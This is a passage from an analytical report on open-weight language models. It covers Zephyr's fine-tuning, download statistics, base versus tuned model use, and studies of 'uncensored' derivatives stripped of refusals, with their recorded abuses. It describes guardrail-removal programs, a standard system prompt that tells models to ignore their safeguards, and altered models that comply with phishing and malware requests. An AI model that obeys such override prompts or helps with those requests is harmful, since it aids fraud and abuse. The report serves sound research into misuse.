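Both stages improved the model's MT-Bench score. The first alone gave 6.64, and adding one pass of DPO raised it to 7.00. DPO without the first stage gave only 4.76, because the model never properly learned the format of a conversation. The final version, with three passes of DPO, reached 7.34, compared with 6.86 for Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, which has ten times as many parameters, and 7.94 for GPT-3.5.

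These scores somewhat overstate Zephyr's quality. GPT-4 graded the test and had also scored the answers used to train Zephyr, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that it favours models trained on its judgements. On MMLU, the test that had revealed Vicuna's weaknesses, Zephyr scored 61% and the large Llama 2 chat model 70%. The untuned Mistral 7B had scored 60% in Mistral's own tests. As with the imitations of ChatGPT, tuning improved the style of the answers much more than the model's knowledge.

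### One base model, three levels of safety

Hugging Face's team aimed only at helpfulness and wrote in the paper that they had not considered safety. They published two versions, alpha and beta, and Vidgen and colleagues tested both. According to Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta* model card, removing the alignment built into the training data raised the model's MT-Bench score and made it more helpful, but also more likely to write problematic text.

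| Tuned model | Base model | MT-Bench score | Unsafe answers, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Mistral 7B | 6.84 | 49% |
| Zephyr alpha | Mistral 7B | 6.88 | 9% |
| Zephyr beta | Mistral 7B | 7.34 | 36% |
| Llama 2 chat, 13 billion | Llama 2 | 6.65 | 0% |

Beta gave four times as many unsafe answers as alpha. The filtering may not explain the whole increase, since the team could have changed other things between versions. But three models made from the same base weights gave unsafe answers at rates from 9% to 49%, and tuning Zephyr took only hours. The later training data made most of the difference, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a base model has a default alignment that matters much in practice.

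Other developers also took the base model in opposite directions. *Balancing Enhancement, Harmlessness, and General Capabilities* (2024) presents Mistral-Plus, a version tuned to be less harmful without losing its general abilities. Nous-Capybara used three datasets with alignment content deliberately removed. Mistral released the base model of the much larger Mixtral 8x22B in April 2024, again by magnet link. Hugging Face and two partners had a tuned version ready the next day, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing Zephyr 141B-A35B*.

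The release was unrestricted, but much of the documented use involved tuned versions of the model. Mistral itself tuned the model before publishing it, the critics mostly tested tuned versions, and the best-known project added instruction training back within a month. Prompting the base model, as Lin, Ravichander and colleagues did, was a workable alternative, although Zephyr's scores suggest that the Instruct version they compared it with was not hard to match. Many people may also have used the base model as it was, for fiction or for sorting text, without writing a paper about it.

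Zephyr is better evidence for the modest claim that a small team could improve another company's model without asking, and that others could then build on the team's work. The Allen Institute for AI soon applied nearly the same DPO settings to the largest Llama 2, and its first attempt succeeded, according to Interconnects. This also shows that the method did not depend on Mistral. Without Mistral 7B, Hugging Face could have started from a small Llama 2, though it would probably have ended up with a weaker model. The recipe has outlasted Zephyr, which no provider on the model marketplace OpenRouter has served since May 2025, according to OpenRouter's *Hugging Face* page.

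### Harm traced to Mistral's models

Röttger's list and the later safety test show what Mistral 7B would write on request, but they don't show that anyone was harmed. Information Security Buzz described later WormGPT variants, one of which used Mixtral. This is the most specific link to crime, and it connects a Mistral model to a product sold to criminals, but not to a particular fraud or victim.

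The link between release and abuse is less direct for Mistral 7B. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues count the base model as uncensored because it has no moderation, and it had the most downloads of any model on their list, over 19 million. They also found abusive applications that ran on uncensored models, but their totals combine models from many developers. Someone who downloaded the base model could just as well have been making a safer version of it, and someone who uses a derivative for a scam may know only the derivative's name.

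### Mistral's releases since 2023

In its 2023 announcement, Mistral already planned proprietary models for businesses, with weights available to paying customers. It has since released models under different licences. According to Mistral AI's *Model weights*, the Mixtral models and Mistral Small have the same Apache licence as Mistral 7B. Mistral Large and Ministral 8B have a research licence, and companies must buy a separate one to use them commercially. The company's stated policy is now to leave its open models without safety tuning, so that users can test and refine moderation for their own purposes. Some critics in 2023 had thought the lack of moderation was an oversight.

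Mistral released the Mistral 3 family, whose largest model has 675 billion parameters, in December 2025. The European Open Source AI Index welcomed the family as a strong European option but said it set no new standard for openness. In early 2026 Mistral released two speech-to-text models, and Willison (2026) noted that only one had open weights.

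## Adoption: how much, by whom and of which versions

People know about Alpaca, GPT-4chan and Zephyr because somebody wrote about them. Most people who download a model never publish anything about it, so evidence of ordinary use has to come from counts of downloads and derivative models, traffic through companies that sell access to models, and surveys.

These sources can disagree by a factor of two or more. Meta put total Llama downloads at 1.2 billion in April 2025. Almost a year later, *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted only 476 million. Its count excludes other people's derivatives, which Meta included. It also starts in November 2023 and filters unexplained spikes out of the older data.

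### What a download count contains

Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files as a download, whether a person or a program made it. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal logs, which count at most one download of a model per user per day. Between June 2020 and August 2025, they found 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of all kinds, including image and speech models. Lambert and Brand count almost as many, 2.04 billion, for about 1,500 language models between November 2023 and March 2026. (Elsewhere they give a total of over 3 billion and don't explain the difference.) Open language models became much more popular toward the end of Lambert and Brand's period, but their looser counting rule probably accounts for a good part of the 2.04 billion.

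Automated downloads can continue for years after people lose interest in a model. vLLM, a popular program for running models, downloads OPT-125M for its automated tests, though hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. To limit this effect, Longpre and colleagues mostly count only downloads of models less than a year old. The filter removes many of these automated downloads, but it also excludes downloads by people still working with Mistral 7B in 2025.

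Download counts also miss a lot of use. A company can download a model once and serve millions of customers from that copy. Cloud providers keep their own copies, and some people download from other sites, such as ModelScope. A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* adds that downloads don't directly measure deployment, revenue or what people do with a model, and replaces the term "market share" with "usage share".

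Both teams have a stake in their findings. Four of the people who wrote the Longpre study work at Hugging Face, which benefits if its website is seen as the centre of the field. Nathan Lambert, who also worked on Zephyr, wrote the founding argument for the ATOM Project, which calls for more American open models, and a growing Chinese lead strengthens his case. He and Brand have at least published the list of models they track, so others can check it.

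### Two million models and their parents

A developer who uploads a derivative to Hugging Face can tag it with the name of its parent model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used the tags of all 1.86 million models on the site to draw family trees. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were compressed copies and five were fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes had descendants. The longest lines ran to nearly 40 generations.

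Advocates of open release hope that strangers will build on one another's work in this way. But a model can have many derivatives that hardly anyone uses. Longpre and colleagues found 1.88 million models on the site, and more than a million of them had been downloaded fewer than 200 times each. Not all of these are derivatives, but most uploads seem to reach almost nobody except their makers.

The family trees are also incomplete. A derivative appears in a tree only if its developer filled in the tag, and Laufer and colleagues treat different sizes of the same model as unrelated.

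One study found that licences tend to loosen from a parent model to the models derived from it. In about 15% of some 320,000 parent-child pairs, the child had a different licence, usually a more permissive one. Models under Llama's licence, for example, tended to have descendants under Apache 2.0, which Mistral had chosen and which has no use restrictions. Some of these changes may breach the original terms, and many honest users of a derivative may not know about Meta's list of banned uses.

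Fine-tuned models also tend to list only one or a few languages, usually English, while the base models they descend from often list many. Chan and colleagues had named models for minority languages among the benefits of cheap fine-tuning. Such projects exist but are not typical of what developers make. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), for example, opens with a broadcaster in New Zealand that is building speech models for te reo Māori. The listings may exaggerate the loss, though, because a model fine-tuned on English text can keep some of its parent's other languages even if its page no longer lists them.

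Longpre and colleagues weighted derivative models by downloads. Ordinary fine-tunes made directly from another model received 21% of downloads, models with continued pretraining 16%, and compressed copies 4%. About 7% went to models at least two steps removed from the original.

Compressed copies have recently become more important. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, three groups that mainly repackage other developers' work received over 22% of downloads. The largest, lmstudio-community, received 16.4%, more than any company that trains models. It converts models so people can run them on their own computers, much as Gerganov's program did for the first LLaMA.

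Companies' share of all downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while that of people with no listed affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Little of this shift may be due to language models, so it may be weak evidence that releasing them openly spreads power. In Longpre and colleagues' hand-checked sample, only 22% of downloads were of models that generate text. Much of the growth in independent work came from hobbyists who trained the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce new artistic styles.

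### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

Mistral led in the first months that Lambert and Brand cover. In December 2023, 57% of new derivatives were based on its models, not counting compressed copies for home use. Meta's share rose from 25% in November 2023 to a peak of 44% in August 2024, soon after the release of Llama 3.1. The share of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. By then Meta had 11%, and European developers together had 4%.

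Downloads changed more slowly. Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025, when each had about 325 million downloads. By March 2026 Qwen had 942 million, almost twice as many as Llama. People were still downloading Llama as its share fell, and its total grew by almost half in those six months. Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads by March, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

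The two download studies rank the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek differently. Lambert and Brand put Qwen far ahead, while Longpre and colleagues found that DeepSeek had 9.6% of the downloads of recent models and Qwen only 4.6%. The studies cover different periods and also count downloads differently. Much of Qwen's lead comes from very small models, which take little compute to run in automated tests, and Longpre and colleagues use a stricter rule that ignores repeated downloads on the same day.

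Traffic through OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests on to many different models, changed much faster. According to Lambert and Brand, Llama models' share of the open-model tokens there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter gave them figures for only the ten most used open models each month, so the zero means that no Llama model was in the top ten, though some may still have been in use. New models can rise just as fast, and one that the phone maker Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27.2% of the tokens by January, although few people had downloaded it. OpenRouter's customers can often switch models by changing a name in a line of code, whereas someone who has fine-tuned a model has to fine-tune the new one too.

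The rise of Chinese models also probably reduced the marginal effect of the later Llamas, even while Llama's download count was still growing. In late 2023, a small team that wanted a good model to build on had few alternatives to Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. By 2025, it could have used Qwen or DeepSeek instead.

### What businesses use and what they pay

Closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, according to Longpre and colleagues' summary of the main result in Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). If both percentages describe the same market, closed models earned nearly five times as much per unit of use as open models. Longpre and colleagues also say that open models cost about a sixth as much to deploy as closed ones.

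The low revenue partly reflects money that customers saved, and a developer earns nothing when someone runs a free copy at home, so low revenue doesn't count against open models. The usage figure is harder for advocates of openness to explain, because most customers apparently preferred a closed model even though an open one would have cost much less.

In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Everyone in these figures used at least one of the two, so they describe developers who had already adopted AI, not developers in general. Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox and presents openness as the reason it exists, would presumably like open models to do well.

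Open models reached production, meaning use in a working product or system, 12 percentage points less often than closed models. The difficulty developers named most often was the cost of computing and infrastructure (27%), followed by security, privacy or compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. The concern about privacy is a little surprising, because the 2026 open letter presents control over one's own data as a major advantage of open weights. A hospital that runs its own model keeps its records on site, but it also becomes responsible for securing the system.

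Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. Competition from open models probably contributed, as the letter's signatories claim, but better chips and more efficient models would have lowered prices anyway, and the estimate doesn't separate these causes. Prices for open models can also rise. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Customers have some protection because other companies can host an open-weight model and charge less.

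That August, eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens on OpenRouter had open weights. Seven of those were Chinese, so at most one of the eight came from Meta or Mistral. DeepSeek also overtook Google in weekly requests, where Google had held first place for 51 weeks.

OpenRouter's top-ten list doesn't establish that the 80% figure for closed models had reversed within a year, because it doesn't give open models' share of the whole market and OpenRouter's customers are unusual. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter's data because its selection of models and customer base are limited, and because the figures favour models that people can't easily buy elsewhere. A company that wants only Claude or GPT can go directly to Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenRouter also has a commercial interest in a market where customers keep switching between many suppliers. Its token counts don't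 distinguish between purposes, so a long romantic story adds as much as a long computer program.

A model can have few paying users and still be downloaded often. By November 2025, the hosting company DeepInfra had withdrawn a tuned version of Mistral 7B because too few customers used it. According to DeepInfra's *Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3* page, the company redirected their requests to a newer and larger Mistral model. Six months later, the withdrawn version was still among the ten most downloaded models of its size, with 31.3 million downloads.

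### Base models and tuned versions

In the discussion with txrx0000, stratos123 objected that hardly anyone uses base models directly. Lambert and Brand's lists of the ten most downloaded models in each size class allow a rough check. In the six classes from one billion parameters up, only six of the 60 models are base models, all from Meta or Mistral, and they received about 7.5% of the downloads.

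Comparing each base model with its own tuned version is fairer. The table gives total downloads in millions up to 23 May 2026. "Under" means that a version missed the top ten for its size, so it presumably had fewer downloads than the tenth-placed model.

| Model | Tuned version | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | under 30.2 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 152.4 | under 30.2 |
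| Llama 3.2 1B | 68.6 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.6 | under 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.9 | 20.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 31.3 | under 30.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 21.2 | under 15.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 6.1 | 4.8 |

The tuned version has more downloads in seven of the ten pairs, and at least five times as many for two of the Llama 3.1 models. But base models are much more popular here than stratos123's remark suggests. The two versions of Llama 3 8B have almost the same number of downloads, and two other base models have more than their tuned versions.

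One of those two is the largest Llama, whose base version has five times as many downloads as the tuned one. This is very unlikely to reflect which version people prefer to talk to, because the model takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and few organisations have the hardware to run it. An automated system probably downloaded the base version repeatedly, though Lambert and Brand don't discuss the case.

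There are better reasons than this oddity to think that most base downloads are for further training and testing. One is that few people want to chat with a model that only continues their text. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* shows the base Mistral 7B continuing the words "This is a test" with an announcement from the American emergency broadcast system.

The models people make from it are more direct evidence. The same page lists 377 fine-tunes, 371 adapters (small sets of extra weights trained to work with the original ones), 85 compressed copies and five merges. Almost nine in ten of these derivatives involved more training. If many people wanted to run the base model as it is, compressed copies would probably make up a larger share. None of the hosting companies that work with Hugging Face offered the model, although the page recorded 17 requests for one to host it.

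People who run models at home seem to prefer tuned ones. Two of the ten most downloaded recent models in the Longpre study are compressed copies of tuned language models, one a small Llama and the other a small Qwen. The table leaves out such copies because other groups publish them. Including them would probably widen the tuned models' lead.

Testing adds to the download count, though it is harder to measure. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* page recommends the tuned versions for assistant-like chat and describes the base models as adaptable for other tasks. It also provides ready-made commands that load the base model into several programs and prompt it with "Once upon a time". Anyone who runs one of these commands to check that a program works may download the base model without having any plans for it.

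So stratos123 was probably right about direct use, but that doesn't fully settle the strong claim, because some fine-tuning involves no alignment tuning. Examples are NovelAI's fiction models or a version of Mistral 7B that a company trains to sort invoices. Both fit txrx0000's idea of people adapting an unaligned model to their own ends. The share of use without alignment tuning is therefore larger than the share of direct base use, but we don't know by how much, because none of the counts separates derivatives like these from assistants such as Zephyr.

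### Base models in 2026

People still regularly download base models from 2023 and 2024. In one month in the summer of 2026, Llama 3.1 8B had about 1.57 million downloads and its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, had 1.5 million, according to Meta's pages for them. The small gap is odd because the newer model can handle much longer texts and scores about as well or better on most of Meta's tests. The older model's downloads likely come partly from old scripts that still name it and from researchers who want to compare their results with earlier work.

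Mistral 7B is less widely used. Version 0.3 of the base model had about 358,000 downloads in a month that summer, and the original version had about 287,000 in data Hugging Face provided in early 2026. Newer models of the same size have long since overtaken both versions, so these numbers are respectable.

Developers still publish new base models, but no longer routinely. Mistral included base versions in the Mistral 3 family of December 2025. Meta published only tuned versions of Llama 3.3, and OpenAI did the same with its gpt-oss models in 2025. Lambert and Brand's lists of large models include three releases from 2026, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5, and all three are tuned.

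Releasing only the tuned version of a model mainly affects people who want to tune it differently, since most users would have chosen the tuned version anyway. Llama 2 came with a base model they could start from, but with gpt-oss they have to start from a model its developer has already tuned.

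## Versions that no longer refuse, and recorded abuse

Some people who retune open-weight models want a version that never refuses a request. Eric Hartford's May 2023 essay *Uncensored Models* is an early defence of making such versions. Hartford had just published several such versions of WizardLM, an assistant that a Microsoft group had built on the first LLaMA. He later made the Dolphin series, which includes versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3. Removing refusals from a published model is now cheap and takes little skill.

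### Hartford's case

Like Vicuna, most open assistants of early 2023 had learned their refusals from ChatGPT's answers. Hartford thought they had also picked up the outlook of American popular culture and a liberal political bias. He agreed that a chatbot on a public website should decline to explain how to make bombs or drugs, and that OpenAI's tuning was good enough for general purposes, but he wanted people to have other models as well.

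Hartford saw no single correct alignment, and he wanted Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each to have a model that suited them. He also argued that tuned models got in the way of legitimate uses. A novelist may need characters who torture and murder, erotic role-play is legal, and wondering how a bomb works is different from building one. He believed a model should obey its owner, as his toaster, car and knife did. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," he wrote. He told readers that they were responsible for whatever they did with the output.

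Hartford's remaining argument is that people who want to add their own values to an assistant need one that follows instructions but has no alignment built in. He made one such model, QuixiAI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, so that others could add alignment "of any sort" separately, according to the model's page.

His point about fiction was a good one. Innocent players had already lost their accounts because of AI Dungeon's filter, and two months after the essay, Meta released a tuned Llama 2 that refused more than a third of Röttger's harmless questions. The argument from ownership is incomplete, because making users responsible only works if somebody can find them, and a person who runs a model at home has nothing like a car's number plate to identify them. The argument about adding values later was fairly weak in 2023, when a developer could start from the base model, as Hugging Face did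 with Zephyr. It is stronger now that some developers publish only tuned versions.

One reader of the essay asked how Hartford could recognise a biased answer in the training data, and whether deleting it would only replace that bias with his own. Another thought the talk of justice was a cover for wanting erotic role-play.

Hartford and txrx0000 want different things. Hartford wants an obedient assistant and leaves the values to its user. He never claims that a model trained on human text shares humanity's values. The record of uncensored versions is therefore a fair test of his position.

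### Two attempts to count them

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had removed their safeguards. By September 2025, the search had found 8,608 of them from 1,303 accounts, about half based on Llama. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, compared with 38.4 million for one ordinary tuned Qwen model.

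Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five ordinary ones. On average, the ordinary models complied fully or partly with 19.2% of the requests, and the altered ones with 80.0%. GPT-5 classified the answers. In a sample of 300, all but about one of its classifications matched Sokhansanj's on whether the model had complied.

The altered models do comply more often than the ordinary ones, but the two percentages are less general than they look. Almost half the requests come from Chinese regulations, so writing a poem in praise of Taiwan's sovereignty counts as complying with an "unsafe" request. One of the five ordinary models, made by DeepSeek, complied with 39% of requests, while the other four averaged only about 14%. Of the 20 altered models, 18 have names that openly indicate the alteration, so the 80% describes models that someone openly made to comply rather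 than all 8,608.

The difference was much clearer on plainly harmful instructions, such as a request for a phishing script. The ordinary models complied with almost none of them and the altered ones with more than 75%. Size made little difference, and a model with 14 billion parameters could comply as readily as one with 70 billion. Sokhansanj measured whether the models complied, not whether a criminal could have used the answers.

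In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues used a different method to find uncensored models. They started with models and training data they already knew to be uncensored, then trained a classifier to recognise others from their descriptions and their links to other models, such as a shared parent or shared data. The classifier identified 11,598 of 17,104 candidates. The number of new ones each month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

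They tested 84 of the models with 55 harmful prompts each and judged all 84 to be uncensored. On average, these models answered 69% of the prompts without a standard refusal phrase, compared with 23% for 22 ordinary models. The rate was highest for malware prompts (89%) and lowest for adult content (40%). The low rate for adult content is odd, since many of these models are made for sexual content, but each category had only five prompts.

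### Copies, base models and role-play

Lin and colleagues identified 8,647 of the 11,598 models as compressed, and nearly all of those are lower-precision copies of an existing uncensored model. Excluding the compressed models leaves 2,951.

In a small test, compression did not make models more likely to answer harmful prompts. The originals answered 72% of them and the compressed copies 68%. Compression makes a model easier to run, so ten compressed copies of a model are not evidence that ten people decided to remove its refusals.

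The download figures need a larger correction. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. The table shows the ten most downloaded models.

| Model | What it is | Downloads (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Base model | 20.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Mistral's own tuned version | 12.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | Mistral's own tuned version | 10.5 |
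| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Base model | 10.0 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Base model | 8.5 |
| Zephyr beta | Hugging Face's assistant | 6.9 |
| GPT-J | Base model | 5.9 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | Base model | 5.7 |
| Pygmalion 6B | Role-play model made from GPT-J | 3.0 |
| StarChat beta | Hugging Face's coding assistant | 2.6 |

Half of these are plain base models from EleutherAI and Mistral, which were not made by removing refusals. They account for about 50 million downloads, and excluding them leaves about 129 million. Mistral's two Instruct versions, published as ordinary assistants, account for another 22.5 million, and excluding them leaves about 107 million. Zephyr and StarChat are harder to classify. Hugging Face did strip alignment from Zephyr's training data, but it was trying to make a more helpful assistant. Without those two, the total is about 97 million.

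Lin and colleagues' broad definition is reasonable for their purpose, since Mistral's Instruct answered nearly half of Vidgen and colleagues' dangerous requests. But 179 million is far too high as a measure of how much people want models without refusals, because most people who downloaded GPT-Neo had probably never thought about refusals.

Sokhansanj's count may include models that still refuse, because the search terms included "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed" as well as "uncensored" and "jailbreak". A roleplay model that plays a shopkeeper in a fantasy game would be counted even if it refused everything that its parent model refused. Sokhansanj does not give a number for each term, so these models can't be subtracted. The search also missed altered models whose makers described them in other words.

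At least 4,609 of the 8,608 entries contain files in the format people mostly use to run compressed models at home. Excluding these entries to correct roughly for copies leaves about 4,000, some of them ordinary role-play models. The two studies' counts are then much closer than their headline figures, at roughly 3,000 to 4,000 distinct models by mid-2025.

The download totals remain further apart, at 97 million (corrected) for Lin and colleagues and 43 million (uncorrected) for Sokhansanj. Even the higher total is about a fifth of the 476 million downloads that Lambert and Brand counted for Meta's own Llama models by March 2026. Uncensored versions are a substantial but minor part of what people do with open weights.

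A May 2026 report by the American broadcaster NPR, published by WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, gives a higher count. According to the report, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. The report doesn't give the number of compressed copies among them. If copies are as common as in Lin and colleagues' data, about 1,500 of the models would be distinct.

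*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report in the Irish Times, describes a program that people had used to make more than 3,500 models without guardrails, with 13 million downloads. Both figures come from the program's author, who wants such models to spread.

The tenfold growth in NPR's figures is probably more reliable than either total, since copies would have inflated the count in both years. But it only measures uploads, and when software automates most of the process, one enthusiast can publish dozens of altered models that nobody else runs.

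### What people use them for

Lin and colleagues read the tags and descriptions that developers had written for their models. Developers described the largest group, 5,056 models, only as offering uncensored content in general. Sexual role-play came next with 3,446 models, followed by other sexual content and sexual stories with about 2,400 each. Smaller groups were for unrestricted coding (807), offensive computer security (413) and hateful or insulting speech (238). Many models fall into several groups.

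To find out who was using the models, Lin and colleagues examined websites that advertised uncensored AI. They could identify the underlying models for 65 sites, and 52 of those used at least one uncensored open model. Thirty-seven of the 52 offered sexual role-play, 15 offered uncensored chat, ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and eight offered sexual stories. The most common model, found at 18 sites, was a role-play model derived from Llama 2. Most of the sites also offered ordinary or closed models such as GPT-4o.

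Role-play dominates these findings partly because two of the seven directories the researchers searched list only sexual chatbots, and they included every site from those two. But the models' own descriptions and the history of AI Dungeon and NovelAI also suggest that role-play is a major use.

Lin and colleagues mention "hundreds of malicious applications" in their abstract, but their table of malicious services lists 57 (43 websites and 14 GitHub programs). They seem to reach the larger number by including all 229 GitHub programs that used an uncensored model. Most of those were harmless programs, for example for processing documents or talking to a voice assistant on one's own computer.

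Even the figure of 57 depends on how "malicious" is defined. Lin and colleagues include all sexual role-play and storytelling, which Hartford considers a legitimate use and is legal for adults in many countries. Counting only hacking and malicious code leaves ten websites.

Lin and colleagues found that 29 of the 37 role-play sites had characters that people could use to produce sexual text about children. Eleven sites hid their sexual characters behind a switch, which helps the sites avoid automatic checks.

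Their main example is Muah.AI, a site for erotic role-play with more than 14,000 active users. It ran on compressed copies of two of Hartford's Dolphin models, one made from Mistral 7B and the other from Llama 3, under names that hid their origins. Subscriptions cost $19.99 to $99.99 a month, and 183 people mentioned in the site's chat group that they had paid. Reporters had found that the site offered role-play prompts associated with child sexual abuse. Muah.AI prohibits these and had begun to remove them, but some of the people who wrote them looked for ways around the rules.

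This is the clearest path in the record from one of the four releases to abusive material. Mistral published a base model, Hartford and his collaborators made a version that doesn't refuse requests, someone else compressed it, and a company sold access to the result. None of them needed anyone's permission. But the more expensive subscriptions also included GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1, and Lin and colleagues don't show which model answered the abusive prompts. The case therefore links the product to both an uncensored model and abuse, but doesn't prove that the lack of refusals caused the abuse.

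Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three crime forums and found only 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty of these advertised products, including WormGPT, and the rest mostly gave advice on building one's own. The low count could mean that criminals seldom use these models, or that people who run free models at home have nothing to sell and no reason to post about them.

Harmful use doesn't always require an uncensored version. Someone fine-tuned one of EleutherAI's small Pythia base models on Hitler's speeches, books and letters, much as Kilcher had fine-tuned GPT-J to make GPT-4chan. When Lin and colleagues gave the fine-tuned Pythia model 192 racist prompts, it answered 94% of them.

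The cases in the NPR report are anecdotes. Several people on X said they had used altered models to make pornography. On a crime forum, someone who wanted AI to make scam calls got a recommendation for a program that removes refusals. The Russian network CopyCop, which seems to have run uncensored versions of Llama 3, is still the best example of an identified group using such a model to deceive the public.

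### Whether anyone can withdraw them

Sokhansanj found that the top five of 1,303 accounts had 60.6% of downloads and the top 20 had 85.8%. The abstract says the top 5% of providers had over 60%. This is almost certainly a slip, because 5% would be about 65 accounts. The largest account, apparently one person's, had 1,593 of the models and over a fifth of the downloads.

Because there are so few important distributors, Hugging Face could disrupt the supply by closing a handful of accounts, but according to Lin and colleagues, it acts only when a user reports a model. It had marked about one in six of the models they found as unsuitable for some audiences. Closing accounts would have less effect than the 60% figure implies, because the big accounts mostly convert and host models, which others could do. A third of the 11,598 models were already on at least one of five other hosting sites, too.

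The developer of the program in the Financial Times report is preparing to keep it available if Hugging Face removes altered models. He told NPR that the powerful would keep their power permanently if only they had unrestricted models. Zuckerberg and txrx0000 make a similar argument, but the argument is easier to accept for a model that discusses politics freely than for one that writes malware.

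The original developers have no remedy for versions already in circulation. Google told the Financial Times that all open models face this problem and that it tests its own before release. Meta declined to comment. OpenAI left some dangerous material out of the training data for gpt-oss, so that the model has less to reveal if someone removes its refusals. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago warned that such a model might be naive and fail to notice that someone was using it for harm. Leaving material out also protects only future releases, since Llama 3 and Mistral 7B will keep whatever they learned.

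This part of the record counts against the modest claim if the test is whether a workable fix exists, because nobody can take back the altered models, even though everyone involved knows about them. How much it counts depends on how much harm the models do, which can't be determined from a list of uploads.

### Exposed servers

For a study from January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days scanning the internet for Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own computer. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but an owner can open it to the whole internet, deliberately or by mistake. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 exposed servers in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

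Llama models were the most common by every measure the researchers used, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2. This is good evidence that people were running Meta's models, not just downloading them. However, it covers only owners who left their systems open to outsiders, which a hospital or bank with competent staff would not do.

At least 201 of the servers, about one in 870, used a standard "uncensored" prompt, an instruction to ignore the model's safeguards. The true number is higher, because the researchers could read only some of the prompts, and a server may run an uncensored version without one. Because the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, some of the 201 models may still have refused requests.

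SentinelOne mostly describes what criminals could do with such servers, and does not trace a particular fraud or attack to any of them. Criminals could generate spam or phishing emails while the owner pays for the electricity, or pass their traffic through a household's connection so that it looks innocent. Nearly half the servers let the model use other software, which makes a break-in more serious. Many of these dangers come from careless setup and would exist even if every model refused harmful requests.

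The findings sounded more alarming as others repeated them. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, a Reuters report carried by Aaj News, refers to "potentially illicit use cases", including fraud, harassment and child sexual abuse material. It says the researchers could see the prompts for about a quarter of the models, and that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harm. That is roughly 2% of all the models observed. One of the researchers, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, went further and called some of the use "obviously criminal", but gave no example.

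The summary on a website run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, leaves out the hedge. *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* states that hackers "are" exploiting thousands of models for scams, phishing, disinformation and child sexual abuse material. An AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD says it doesn't represent the organisation's official views. According to the page, the source describes no discrete incident, yet the database classifies the study as an incident instead of a hazard. Anyone who counts incidents there will therefore count a scan of servers as a recorded harm.

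### Plots and attacks

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a group that studies how terrorists use technology, had recorded more than 30 real terrorist plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an operational assistant. It links these cases to more than 70 deaths and at least 11 AI tools.

These totals don't separate open models from closed ones, and they don't show that anyone died because of what an AI wrote. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots with their guardrails in place to plan mass violence. The tracker is therefore strong evidence that violent people use AI, but not that they use uncensored versions. It probably undercounts recent cases, because arrests and prosecutions can come months or years after the conduct.

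The evidence of abuse involving uncensored versions in particular is a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room. Someone there said they had used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on Trump Tower, according to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit group cited by NPR. NPR does not report that an attack followed, and people in such chats have reasons to boast.

Tech Against Terrorism also put harmful prompts to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would turn up. Presenting the same request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Two models that had lost their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

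The other results show no clear split between open and closed models. The two safest models were Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's closed Claude. Because Falcon3's weights are open, though, anyone may be able to undo its good behaviour.

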